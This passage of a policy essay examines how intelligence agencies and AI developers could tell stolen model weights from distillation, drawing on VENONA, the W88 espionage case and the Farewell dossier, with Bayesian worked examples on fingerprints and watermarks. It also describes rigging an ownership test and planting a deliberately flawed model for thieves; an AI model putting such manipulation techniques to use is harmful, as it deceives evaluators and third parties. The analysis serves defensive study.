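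The KGB found out about VENONA despite the secrecy. OSTI dates the discovery to 1949, when Moscow learned of it from Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who spied for the KGB. The NSA's history suggests that the KGB knew something earlier. Elizabeth Bentley, a former KGB courier, told the FBI in 1945 that in 1944 the KGB had acquired limited information about the codebreaking. Bill Weisband, a KGB agent, worked in the codebreakers' Russian section from 1945 until his arrest in 1950. But the KGB could not take back messages that the Americans had already copied. Old intercepts can be reliable because the rival wrote them before it knew that anyone was reading.

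### What the messages left out

The VENONA decrypts contained far more about the theft than about how Soviet scientists used what they received. The telegrams went between Moscow and its offices abroad, and a Soviet weapons laboratory had no reason to discuss its experiments in them. Couriers carried the documents. In one message, the New York office told Moscow that it had 56 rolls of film from a single agent.

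In a partly decrypted message of 10 April 1945, Moscow told New York that Fuchs's information was "of great value" and included the first news from that office about the electromagnetic method of separation, a way to produce uranium for bombs. A similar message about an AI model would be evidence that the thief had opened the file and found it useful, which its developer could not learn from server logs.

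Codenames also misled the analysts. Julius Rosenberg was first ANTENNA and then LIBERAL, though it helped that one message gave the name of LIBERAL's wife as "Ethel". But a footnote to another translation identified BUMBLE-BEE as David Greenglass, an atomic spy, until somebody corrected it by hand to Walter Lippmann, the newspaper columnist. A laboratory might well give a stolen model a codename too. Analysts could then mistake the laboratory's own model for the stolen one, or miss the stolen one.

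Human sources could have helped earlier. Benson and Warner (1996) write in *Venona*, an NSA and CIA volume, that at least three defectors from Soviet intelligence were in the United States before it entered the war. These defectors could have provided fairly current information if officials had questioned them in depth. Bentley went to the FBI in 1945, before Gardner could read any KGB message, and named government employees who were passing documents to the Soviets. When her story became public in 1948, critics called it hearsay. VENONA supported much of it, but the public did not learn this until 1995.

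### Who could do this work in the United States

| Organisation | What it could contribute | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Intercepted messages and data from foreign networks | Encryption, closed networks and rules on Americans' messages |
| CIA | Human sources abroad | Finding someone with access can take years |
| FBI | Investigations of disloyal employees and foreign spies in the United States | It has little reach inside a rival state |
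| Director of National Intelligence | Priorities for the agencies, and a joint assessment | The Director's office relies on other agencies to collect |
| NIST's AI evaluators | Tests of a suspect model | They need access to the model |
| AI companies | Checksums, fingerprints, usage records and people who know the model | They usually cannot see classified intelligence |

The main public order on this work is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. It requires the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collection and analysis of foreign AI that threatens American security or competitiveness, including how other countries use it, and the Secretary of State to develop a strategy for sharing the findings with allies. The published text does not mention stolen models, though a stolen model in a rival's cyber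 unit would easily fit the description. The classified annex that the memorandum called for within 90 days may be more specific.

Agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing" AI companies. The partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, helping to vet employees, testing models together and improving data-centre security. The NSA's AI Security Center is to do much of this work. Distillation is the only form of illicit acquisition mentioned in the passage.

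The memorandum's list of recipients omits the Commerce Department, which contains NIST and the bureau that licenses chip exports. The FBI is on the list but is not among the agencies ordered to form the partnerships, although it would investigate an employee who sold a model. These gaps may not matter much in practice because other parts of the memorandum let agencies consult one another, though someone would still have to remember to do so.

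Officials' public language can make it hard to tell what they have found. In April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, released a memorandum on industrial-scale Chinese campaigns against American AI. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) describes foreign entities breaking into American networks to extract frontier models, which sounds like weight theft. But it also reports Kratsios's view that the resulting models lack the originals' full capabilities, which fits distillation much better.

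### What former officials told Congress

At a House Intelligence Committee hearing on 21 July 2026, Frank Cilluffo, a former White House homeland security official, said that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier AI companies. He wanted the government to rethink counterintelligence, the work of detecting and stopping foreign spies, because the government no longer holds all the important secrets. H.R. McMaster, Trump's national security adviser in his first term, blamed part of the delay on counterterrorism, which drew resources away from tracking China's efforts to place spies in American firms in the years after the September 11 attacks.

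DiMolfetta adds that the White House has ordered agencies to help protect American AI but has not created a dedicated counterintelligence framework for it, although it has done so for quantum computing. The witnesses' warning is plausible, but as former officials they may not know about the newest secret programmes. The testimony DiMolfetta reports is also mainly about protecting American laboratories, not about what China does with anything it takes from them.

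*US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 5 October that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, had also taken charge of AI policy at the White House. His new job includes domestic technology and economic policy. A finding about a stolen model could now reach the person who shapes the response without passing through several offices. But analysts may feel pressure to produce findings that suit their director's policies. A company may also hesitate to report an embarrassing theft to the intelligence agencies if their director has a say in the rules it must follow.

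### Why nobody may see the whole picture

Suppose the NSA intercepts a list of 200 checksums from a foreign laboratory. The agency would need the developer's own list to tell that they belong to an unreleased American model. The developer could check them in seconds, but its engineers may not have clearance to see the intercept. A researcher at the company might also recognise a codename that an intelligence analyst would not.

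The developer could solve part of this problem by giving the NSA its checksums in advance. The NSA could then look for matches without showing the developer anything. But the list might reveal how many unreleased models the developer has and when it trained them, and the developer would have to trust the NSA to keep this secret. If the NSA found a match, it would have to decide whether warning the developer might expose its source.

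NSPM-11 may make some companies less willing to share information. It tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Under one of those policies, no company can have the power to switch off or degrade an AI system that the military depends on. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for threat intelligence sharing, so a contract dispute need not end cooperation. But a dispute is unlikely to encourage a company to volunteer more information.

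Developers may also worry about antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. NSPM-11 does not address this. Exchanging checksums or attackers' network addresses should be fairly safe, but jointly deciding prices, customers or release dates would be much riskier. Anthropic compared some of its distillation evidence with other companies before its February disclosure. If companies are still nervous, each could report separately to a government office that combines the results.

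### The status of Section 702

Congress let the NSA's best-known legal power over American communications companies expire on 12 June 2026. That power, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, lets agencies obtain the messages of foreigners abroad from these companies without a separate court order for each target. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Collection can continue under existing court orders until they run out, and Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives the last day as 17 March 2027.

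As of 18 November, congressional negotiators had not decided whether to restore Section 702 through the annual defence bill. Jim Himes and Mark Warner, senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, want to renew it before the new Congress begins. Democratic Senator Ron Wyden opposes renewing it without major reforms.

If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a court order for each target, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The government will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That should be possible for a hacker who works for a ministry, but may be harder for an engineer at a private Chinese company. Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley have suggested that an executive order could fill the gap if necessary.

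Section 702 is probably more useful against distillation than against the hidden use of stolen weights, because a reseller of Claude accounts may use American email and cloud services, while a military laboratory can keep its messages on Chinese systems. U.S. agencies can still spy on those systems from abroad under other powers. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports the government's claim that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. That figure does not measure the program's contribution on AI, where some of the most important messages may never pass through an American company's systems.

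### The warrant dispute and a suspected employee

Section 702 could matter a great deal if an insider took the weights. If a developer suspected that an American employee had sent its model to China, the FBI could search messages collected under Section 702 for the employee's email address to see whether a foreign target had written to him. The House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Himes One Page Fact Sheet on FISA Section 702* (2026) explains that companies also count as "U.S. persons", so searching for the developer's name raises the same legal question as searching for the employee's address.

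Civil-liberties groups want a court to approve searches for Americans' data in advance. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Guariglia (2026) argued in *The 702 Ultimatum* that Congress should add a warrant requirement or let the law lapse. The FBI's published count of these searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. But Goitein (2026) told Congress that the FBI had failed to track all its searches, so the true number may be much higher. She also objected that a 2024 law had greatly widened the range of companies the government can force to help.

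In *Section 702*, a defence of the programme, the Washington think tank CSIS argues that the government does not need a warrant to read information it already lawfully holds. In February 2025 a federal district court became the first to disagree. The court required probable cause for each search for information about an American unless an established exception applied, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*. The case was back before an appeals court in March 2026.

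A warrant requirement would probably do little to hinder a strong investigation of weight theft. If server records show that an employee copied the model, and there is evidence that the employee met a foreign official, the FBI should be able to persuade a judge. The developer could also consent to a search for its own name. The requirement would mainly obstruct searches of employees against whom there is no evidence yet, which are the searches that worry civil-liberties groups most.

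The partnerships in NSPM-11 raise a similar concern, because help with "personnel vetting" could give agencies information about thousands of employees who have done nothing wrong. EPIC, a privacy group, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

### Britain's arrangements

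Britain divides the work in much the same way. GCHQ intercepts communications, MI6 runs human sources abroad and MI5 looks for foreign spies at home. GCHQ also contains the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises companies openly, so a British developer can seek help from the agency that holds the intercepts. The AI Security Institute, which is separate from GCHQ, tests frontier models.

British law already requires something close to the warrant that American reformers want. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, GCHQ can collect foreign communications in bulk, but its analysts generally need a further warrant to pick out the content of messages from someone known to be in Britain. A minister issues the warrant and a senior judge must approve it. They consider whether the search is necessary and proportionate, which may be easier to show than probable cause. Still, the British example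 weakens the argument that an intelligence service could not function with such a rule.

Any plan to share findings with allies also has to protect those findings from spies inside the allies' services. By 1948 British analysts were working full-time on VENONA in Virginia, and Britain identified some of the agents behind the codenames. But Kim Philby, the British official who regularly received summaries of the translations in Washington, was spying for the Soviet Union.

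## How are conflicting signs turned into a judgement?

When a rival's AI suddenly improves, stolen weights are one of at least five plausible explanations. The rival may also have distilled somebody else's model, stolen research ideas, built on an open-weight model or made the progress itself. Several of these can be true at once, and most signs fit more than one.

| Sign | Stolen weights | Distillation | Stolen ideas | Open-weight model | Own progress |
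|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights match the developer's secret model | Yes | No | No | No; they match a public model | No |
| Secret prompts get the planted reply | Yes, unless the thief removed the mark | Depends on the mark | No | No | No |
| Answers resemble the developer's | Strongly | Partly | Slightly | Only if the two models are related | Sometimes |
| Developer's logs show mass questioning | Not needed | Yes, if anyone spots it | No | No | No |
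| Rival needs a large training run | No | A smaller one | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lead lasts for several generations | Not from the weights alone | Only with fresh answers | Yes | Only with new public releases | Yes |

The evidence in the top row would settle most cases, but a rival with something to hide will not hand over the file, so analysts usually have to work with the other rows.

### When the thief takes ideas

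*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examines the theft of techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Examples include a new way to clean training data or a trick for running a model on fewer chips. Some ideas fit into a few sentences, so an engineer can give one away at a party without touching a file server. The study lists 44 ways ideas can get out.

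Between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, so a year of better methods had roughly the same effect as tripling the number of chips. A thief still needs chips, data and engineers to use stolen methods. These methods take longer to produce results than stolen weights, which work as soon as somebody runs them, but they can improve every later model. A lead that grows over several generations is therefore evidence against weight theft alone, though a thief can also learn some of a developer's methods by studying the weights.

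The theft of ideas is also the hardest of the five explanations to prove. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some training tricks leave no visible trace in the finished model, and that another laboratory may discover the same trick independently within weeks. An investigator would need evidence of how the idea got from one laboratory to the other, such as a message, an employee who changed jobs or a pointless mistake that both laboratories made.

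DeepSeek's early success shows how explanations can overlap. Its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones, although DeepSeek reported using far less computing. The RAND study partly credits better algorithms, while the US agencies' September advisory credits distillation. DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure covers only the final training run, and the RAND study cites an estimate of well over $500 million for its hardware. Better algorithms, distillation and more hardware could all have contributed, and none of them requires stolen weights.

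### A worked example

Bayes' rule is a way to combine such signs. For each explanation, the analyst multiplies its probability before the new evidence by the chance of seeing that evidence if the explanation were true. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives the new probabilities:

P(theft | sign) = P(sign | theft) × P(theft) / sum of P(sign | explanation) × P(explanation)

Suppose a rival releases a surprisingly good model. The numbers in this example are invented, and to keep the arithmetic short, it assumes that exactly one of three explanations is the main source of the advance. The analyst starts with a probability of 5% for weight theft, 60% for distillation and 35% for the rival's own progress. Then the developer notices that the rival's model writes much like its own. Later, the rival's model gives the replies that the developer had planted as a secret mark.

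| | Weight theft | Distillation | Own progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 5% | 60% | 35% |
| Chance of a similar style | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability after the similar style | 7.6% | 80.7% | 11.8% |
| Chance of a matching mark | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Probability after the match | 86.6% | 13.2% | 0.2% |
| Same, if distilled models inherit the mark 20% of the time | 24.7% | 75.3% | 0.1% |

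The similar style is only weak evidence of theft, because distillation would produce it almost as often. It is mainly evidence against the rival having developed the model independently, and even there it can mislead. *Holmes* (2025) applied an ownership test to image-recognition models that researchers had fine-tuned on different data. The test classified each of two models as stolen from the other.

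The matching mark is much better evidence, because it is 70 times as likely under theft as under distillation. But if distilled models inherit the mark 20% of the time, it is only 3.5 times as likely under theft, and distillation is again the best explanation. The suspect model is the same in the last two rows of the table, and only the assumed rate of inheritance differs.

That assumption needs a test for each kind of mark. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) reports a test of a mark tied to one subject, school mathematics. The new model gave the marked response to 57 of 100 test questions, well above the threshold of 22, when 50 of the 1,000 questions used for distillation came from that subject, and to none when no distillation questions did. So the right number depends partly on what the rival asked, which the developer may not know.

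Whether a watermark survives imitation also depends on its design. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026) trained new robot-control models to imitate marked ones. One mark became undetectable in the imitators, with an AUC of about 50%, while a simpler one gave 74% to 87%. A developer that wants to prove weight theft should choose a mark that disappears under imitation, because finding it in a suspect model would point to copied weights.

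It should also distil some models from an unmarked version and test those. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) did this for a text watermark trained into the weights, and the unmarked group set off slightly more false alarms than the 1% target. In the example, a rise in the false-alarm rate for distilled models from 1% to 2% would lower the probability of theft from 87% to 77%.

### What false positives and base rates do to the answer

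The chance that an accusation is wrong can be much higher than the false positive rate. In the example, only 1% of distilled models would match, but a match still leaves a 13% chance that the rival did not steal the weights, because distillation was much more probable than theft to begin with.

The starting probability of theft, or base rate, is the least well-supported number in the calculation, because no government or developer has publicly confirmed such a theft by a state. If the analyst starts with 1% and scales up the probabilities of the other two explanations so the total is still 100%, the same evidence gives a 55% probability of theft. Starting with 20% gives 97%. An honest analyst would show the decision-maker all three results.

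Using a larger number of secret prompts can reduce chance matches. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) tested six marked and 14 unmarked models, requiring a minimum number of matches to identify a model as marked, and found that about ten prompts separated the two groups fairly well. But extra prompts do not help if a distilled model has inherited the whole set.

A failed match is weak evidence against theft if the thief is likely to have removed the mark. In the example, a failed match after the finding of similar style reduces the probability of theft from 7.6% to 2.4%, assuming 70% of thieves leave the mark intact. If a capable state would remove it 90% of the time, the probability only falls to 6.9%.

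Analysts can also mistakenly count the same evidence twice. Suppose two agencies each report the matching mark, but both got it from one test by the developer. An analyst who treats the reports as separate tests will put the probability of theft at 99.8%, when the evidence supports only 87%. The September advisory and Anthropic's February post may also rest on the same evidence.

### What "likely" and "high confidence" mean

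Intelligence agencies usually report such judgements in words that have official definitions. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence defines the American terms in *Analytic Standards* (2015), and the UK government defines the British ones in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| American term | Probability | British term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
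| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

The British scale leaves gaps between its probability ranges, perhaps to discourage arguments over a few percentage points. It also gives "realistic possibility" a higher probability than many readers would guess. The September advisory said that Chinese companies had distilled American models "likely with Chinese government awareness". If "likely" had its standard American meaning, the agencies put the probability of government awareness at 55% to 80%, which leaves a 20% to 45% chance that the government was unaware.

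These scales exist because people interpret ordinary words differently. A CIA survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers found reasonable agreement on the meaning of "likely" and "probable" but none on "possible", "might" or "we believe". The policy officers consistently assigned lower probabilities to these terms than the analysts did. A warning that a rival "might" have stolen a model could therefore sound more serious to its author than to the official who has to act on it.

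Confidence, unlike likelihood, describes how good the evidence and reasoning are, so an analyst can have high confidence that something is unlikely. The National Intelligence University found that agencies base confidence mainly on the quality of their sources, and that some also consider the number of assumptions and the risk of deception. Senior readers were confused by sentences that contained both a likelihood and a confidence level, which ODNI forbids.

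In the worked example, an analyst could write that the rival very likely holds the weights. The analyst's next sentence should say that confidence is low, because the judgement depends on an untested assumption about whether distilled models inherit the mark. ODNI's rules also require analysts to explain what follows if such an assumption is wrong, and here "very likely" would become "unlikely".

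### Who might want to mislead the analyst?

A state that has stolen a model can disguise the theft as distillation, a more ordinary offence. If everyone already believes that its companies distil American models, it can keep buying accounts and querying those models. The queries in the developer's logs will then seem to explain any resemblance between its model and the stolen one. It can also publish a plausible account of its own research. Analysts then need a sign that distillation cannot explain, such as a mark that distilled models do not inherit.

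A state might also pretend to hold a model it doesn't have, to look stronger in a crisis or to send the developer on a damaging search for a traitor. Good answers would prove little if the developer sells access to the model, because the state could secretly pass each question to the developer's service. The developer could instead ask for the model's activations on a new question, since ordinary users can't obtain activations.

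Evidence can also point to the wrong country or company, for example if a hacking group uses another state's tools or an accuser rigs the test. *SELF* (2025) demonstrated such rigging on a variant of HuRef that lets the tester choose some of the input. Carefully chosen input raised the measured similarity of two unrelated models from 28% to 95% without changing either model. A neutral examiner should therefore choose the test input.

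Even a small chance of deception can substantially lower the probability of theft. In the worked example, if there is a 2% chance that somebody arranged the match, whatever the true explanation, the probability falls from 87% to 67%. The stronger the genuine evidence, the more a small chance of fakery matters, because innocent causes would rarely produce such a match.

### The W88 warhead

American officials faced most of these problems in the 1990s, when they tried to work out whether China had stolen the design of the W88, a small, modern nuclear warhead for the Trident II submarine missile. China's nuclear tests between 1992 and 1996 suggested that it was developing small warheads too. Some American analysts suspected espionage, but China could also have made the advance itself.

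In 1995 a volunteer gave the CIA a secret Chinese document from 1988. It contained design information on the W88 and technical information on five other American warheads. The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent the volunteer. The Congressional Research Service's *China*, an overview of the case, lists several possible explanations. China may have wanted to make its nuclear forces look more formidable, to start a disruptive spy hunt in the United States or to raise the volunteer's standing with the CIA. Or a rival of China may have planted the document in Taiwan.

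But a dishonest source can deliver a genuine document. American weapons designers could compare this one with the real W88, much as an AI developer could compare a list of checksums with its own files. The designers could not check what the volunteer had left out or what China had done with the information.

| Question | What the evidence supported | What some people assumed |
|---|---|---|
| What did China have? | At least basic design information on the W88 | Knowledge equal to America's |
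| Where did it leak? | Somewhere among many organisations that had it | Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory |
| Who passed it on? | Unknown | Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there |
| How did China use it? | Probably to speed up its own programme | To build a near-copy of the W88 |

The Energy Department, which runs the weapons laboratories, asked a panel of weapons designers and intelligence analysts to review the evidence. In September 1995 the panel set out its conclusions in nine points on two pages. *The Predicate*, a chapter of *The Bellows Report* (2000), the Justice Department's review of the case, describes them. The panel found that China had obtained some secret information, which had helped it avoid unproductive research. But the panel thought China might have made the advances on its own, and it knew that many people in the American nuclear weapons complex had access to the information.

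The FBI never received the nine points. The Energy Department's intelligence office briefed the bureau in October 1995 without any weapons designer present, and misrepresented the panel's findings. The published chapter redacts exactly what the office said. From 1996 to early 1999, the FBI investigated what the review calls "the wrong crime".

### How the FBI missed the warnings

An FBI cable from October 1995 reported that the leak could not be limited to any one laboratory. In the summer of 1996, the CIA warned of a problem with the volunteer's document, and the FBI suspended its investigation. The FBI resumed it in August, after the Energy Department stood by its conclusion. In September, a scientist told agents that the Navy and contractors also had plans for the W88. The department may have been right about the document, since none of the panel members interviewed later disagreed, but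 the document's authenticity did not show where the leak had occurred.

In 1997 the CIA wrote its own assessment, which contradicted what the Energy Department had told the FBI. The FBI supplied an attachment that repeated the Energy Department's mistaken version. *The Predicate* calls this "an amazing example of circular reasoning". The attachment came from the same mistaken briefing, but a hurried reader could easily have taken it as independent support.

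The narrow focus on Los Alamos also made Lee look more suspicious than the evidence justified. Suppose, for illustration, that 2,000 people had access to the information and 1% of them fitted the investigators' profile. Twenty people would then fit it, most or all of them innocent. If investigators checked only one laboratory, they might find just one of the 20 and mistake the match for proof of guilt. An AI company's employee who had opened a model's file and recently visited China could be wrongly suspected in the same way.

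### Two official verdicts in 1999

The damage assessment came out in April 1999. The CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999) explains that the assessors had to separate what they knew, what they did not know, what they could not know, what they judged from evidence and what they speculated from experience. The published findings mostly keep these categories separate. China had obtained at least basic W88 design information by espionage, but the assessors did not know whether it had any blueprints. They judged that espionage had "probably accelerated" China's programme, and that China was more likely to have used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones.

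The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Key Findings of the Intelligence Community Damage Assessment* says that the shares of China's progress that came from spying, published research, contacts with foreign scientists and its own work "cannot be determined". An AI developer might face the same difficulty even if it could prove that a rival had its weights, because the rival might have used them for one experiment or for everything.

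A month later, a House committee chaired by Representative Christopher Cox published a much more alarming report. It said China had stolen information on seven American warheads, giving it design information "on a par with our own". Committee member John Spratt called that last claim "a reach", according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions*. The committee had learned of the W88 only in mid-October 1998, two and a half months before it approved its report. The Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* says the committee's record on the subject was much thinner than its record on satellite companies.

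The damage assessment's more cautious verdict is a better guide than the Cox committee's. Cox's defenders argued that the committee's main findings rested on classified evidence, which outsiders cannot check. But the president's intelligence advisers, who saw hundreds of documents and interviewed over 100 witnesses, sided with the damage assessment. They rejected both the claim that China had learned very little and the claim that it had nearly duplicated the W88.

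### The case against Wen Ho Lee

In December 1999 prosecutors charged Lee with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons information, but they never charged him with espionage. He spent about nine months in jail without bail. He then pleaded guilty to one count, for copying computer files, and the judge apologised to him.

The Attorney General's Review Team, which wrote the Bellows report, severely criticised the investigation but also said that Lee had copied some of the country's most valuable nuclear secrets, including one large set in 1997, when he was already under investigation. The Congressional Research Service notes that the information was not classified at the time. Whether or not the files were classified, copying them was not evidence that he had given China the W88 design in the 1980s. The team also rejected allegations that officials had picked Lee as a suspect because of racial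 bias, and instead blamed a misleading Energy Department report for steering the FBI towards him and his wife.

In April 1999 the FBI widened its search beyond Los Alamos, and by late 2000 it was looking mainly at the Defense Department and its contractors. By then, potential witnesses had read about the case in the newspapers, and any evidence from the 1980s was more than a decade old. Nobody appears to have been convicted of giving China the W88 information.

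## What could defenders do with the knowledge?

In the W88 case, a wrong judgement misdirected the FBI's investigation for about three years. A wrong judgement about a stolen AI model would do far less harm if defenders responded by fixing faulty software, because the software needed fixing anyway. Defenders can therefore begin some responses on little more than a suspicion. Other responses, such as sanctions and sabotage, require good evidence of who holds the model or where it runs.

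| Response | What defenders must know | Confidence needed | Time | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find and fix software flaws | The model is gone, and which version | Low | Days to find the first flaws; months or years until everyone installs the fixes | Owners do not install the fixes |
| Replace the stolen version in the developer's own service | The same | Moderate | Weeks or months | The replacement has the same weaknesses |
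| Warn likely targets in order of danger | What the rival uses the copy for | Moderate | Days | The rival changes its targets |
| Expel spies or feed them doctored technology | Who steals, and by what route | High | Months or years | The thief notices |
| Restrict trade | Who holds the model | Specific facts that give reasonable cause | Months | The company trades through a new subsidiary |
| Prosecute | Who took it | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | Years | The suspect stays abroad |
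| Confront the rival government | Who holds it, with evidence fit to show | High | Months | The government denies everything |
| Sabotage the copy | Where every important copy runs | Very high | Months or years of preparation | A backup survives |

The times and most of the confidence levels are rough estimates.

### Fixing the flaws before the thief uses them

A developer whose model has been stolen still has the original. The developer can use it to search for flaws in browsers, operating systems and other common software, then report them to the maintainers. Using the same version matters because an unreleased model may find flaws that last year's release misses.

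The benefit depends on how many searches each side runs. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each search by the model has a 5% chance of finding any particular one. After 50 searches, the developer should have found about 92 of them. A thief who also ran 50 searches would probably find seven of the remaining eight. If the developer ran 100 searches, an average of less than one flaw would remain. Real flaws vary in difficulty, so a few would remain even after a very long search. A thief with a head start may also have used the most useful flaws already.

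The method works less well against distillation. A distilled model's abilities differ somewhat from the original's, so the original is only a rough guide to which flaws the distilled model can find.

FireEye, an American security company, faced a simpler version of this problem in December 2020. Hackers it believed were working for a state had stolen the tools it used to attack customers' networks as a test of their defences. FireEye did not know whether the thieves would use the tools or publish them, and had not seen anyone do either (FireEye, 2020). It announced the theft and released countermeasures in the same blog post, more than 300 of them according to its chief executive, Kevin Mandia (SiliconANGLE, 2020).

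Many of these countermeasures were signatures, patterns that security software can look for in files or network traffic. FireEye also listed the flaws that customers needed to fix. The list was short and easy to act on because none of the tools used a flaw unknown to the software's maker.

A stolen model has no such simple signature. FireEye's tools were finished programs, so every copy contained much the same code, but a model can write a new program for each attack. The model's weights have fixed checksums, but those files never reach a victim. A developer can still imitate FireEye's list of flaws, though it has to run the model to produce the list and can never be sure it is complete.

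Even a complete list would not be enough. Schneier (2020), in *FireEye Hacked*, contrasts FireEye's loss with the theft of the NSA's hacking tools, which North Korea and Russia later used in attacks that cost more than $10 billion. The NSA had reportedly warned Microsoft, which fixed the Windows flaw behind the worst of these attacks about two months before the first one, but many victims had not installed the fix.

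The developer should also consider replacing the stolen version in its own service, because any weakness the thief finds in the copy is also in the version customers use. But a replacement fine-tuned from the same weights may share many of those weaknesses.

### Who needs a warning first?

Knowing what the rival does with its copy lets defenders decide whom to help first. CNAS mentions several Chinese groups that could benefit from better models. Volt Typhoon has gained footholds in American critical infrastructure, and Salt Typhoon broke into major telephone companies. The PLA's Unit 61716, which runs psychological warfare against Taiwan, has worked with a Chinese company on a system that uses DeepSeek.

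If a stolen model went to Volt Typhoon, electricity and water companies would need help first. If it went to Unit 61716, defenders should probably contact Taiwanese election officials and social media companies first. There is no public evidence that either group has stolen weights.

The ranking can go out of date in an afternoon, because the first unit can send the file to a second. A warning can also expose its source. Suppose the NSA intercepts a list of 12 target companies and warns them. If all 12 change their passwords that week, the attackers may realise someone has read their list. The NSA could hide the 12 among 500 companies that receive a general warning, but people tend to ignore general warnings.

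### Farewell: from stolen secrets to expelled spies

The Farewell case is the best-known example of a government acting on detailed knowledge of technology theft. In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel who evaluated stolen Western technology, began helping French intelligence. Weiss writes in *The Farewell Dossier* that Vetrov supplied 4,000 KGB documents. They named more than 200 officers of Line X, the KGB branch that collected the technology, and gave over 100 leads to its recruits. They also showed what Line X still wanted.

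The KGB rebuilt its technology espionage in 1970, and the West didn't see the full extent of it until about 11 years later. By then Line X had met between two-thirds and three-quarters of its collection targets. The CIA briefed NATO governments, which expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet officers and sources, and Line X's operations in Europe collapsed.

The evidence for what the CIA did with the KGB's wish list is weaker. Weiss, who worked on President Reagan's National Security Council staff, says he proposed in January 1982 that the United States supply products that looked genuine but would later fail. He writes that doctored computer chips reached Soviet military equipment, that flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and that false plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. His account is plausible, but he was describing the success of his own idea, and he cites a trade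 magazine for the programme's existence.

A more famous story, about a pipeline explosion, is disputed. Thomas Reed, another former official on the council's staff, wrote in a memoir that the CIA had doctored pipeline software and caused a huge blast in Siberia. The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'* reported his claim before the book appeared. Weiss mentions the turbines but no explosion. Unredacted's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013), from an American archive that specialises in declassified documents, found no government records of the blast and had to rely largely on Reed.

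Vasily Pchelintsev, who headed the KGB office in the region, said that Reed must mean an explosion in April 1982. He blamed it on builders who had not weighted the pipe down in marshland or left it room to expand, according to The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*. Workers repaired the damage in a day. Pchelintsev had a motive to deny that the CIA had fooled his service. But if the explosion happened in April, it came only about three months after Weiss's proposal, and in that time the CIA would have had to alter the software, let the KGB steal it and wait for somebody to install it.

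An AI developer that found out how a thief got in could leave the route open and put a flawed model there for the thief to steal next time. The flaw would have to stay hidden while the thief tested the model, much as a secret mark stays hidden until someone sends the right prompt. The developer could not alter weights the thief had already copied.

Weiss argued that the operation against Line X would succeed even if the KGB discovered it, because the KGB would then start to distrust everything it had stolen. The same approach could work well with AI, since a hidden fault among a trillion weights is probably harder to find than one in a turbine. But somebody could leak or sell the faulty model, and it could then harm people who had nothing to do with the theft.

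A developer can counter distillation by giving worse answers to suspicious accounts, though an honest customer flagged by mistake would then be paying for bad answers. Anthropic has been working on ways to make its answers less useful for training, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*.

### Sanctions and criminal charges

Just Security proposes that Washington punish distillation in three phases, so that companies have a reason to stop before the worst penalties arrive.

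1. Put the companies on the Entity List, which restricts exports to them. The government needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a company threatens American security or foreign policy interests. This is a fairly low standard.
2. Create a new sanctions programme. It could stop American cloud companies from renting computers to the listed companies for AI training, and penalise individual executives and the resellers of false accounts.
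3. Freeze the companies' American assets and ban almost all dealings with them. Foreign cloud companies that kept helping them would risk the same treatment.

The first phase may not achieve much. Washington put Zhipu AI on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. In September 2026, US agencies accused the company, now called Z.AI, of distilling American models. An export restriction does not stop a company from buying chatbot accounts through a middleman. Just Security reports that other listed Chinese companies set up unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks, and that Washington had suspended a rule against this until November 2026 as part of a trade truce.

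Stolen weights would make some of this legally easier. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 provides for sanctions over stolen trade secrets. Just Security doubts that a model's answers count as trade secrets, but a secret file of weights is much more likely to qualify.

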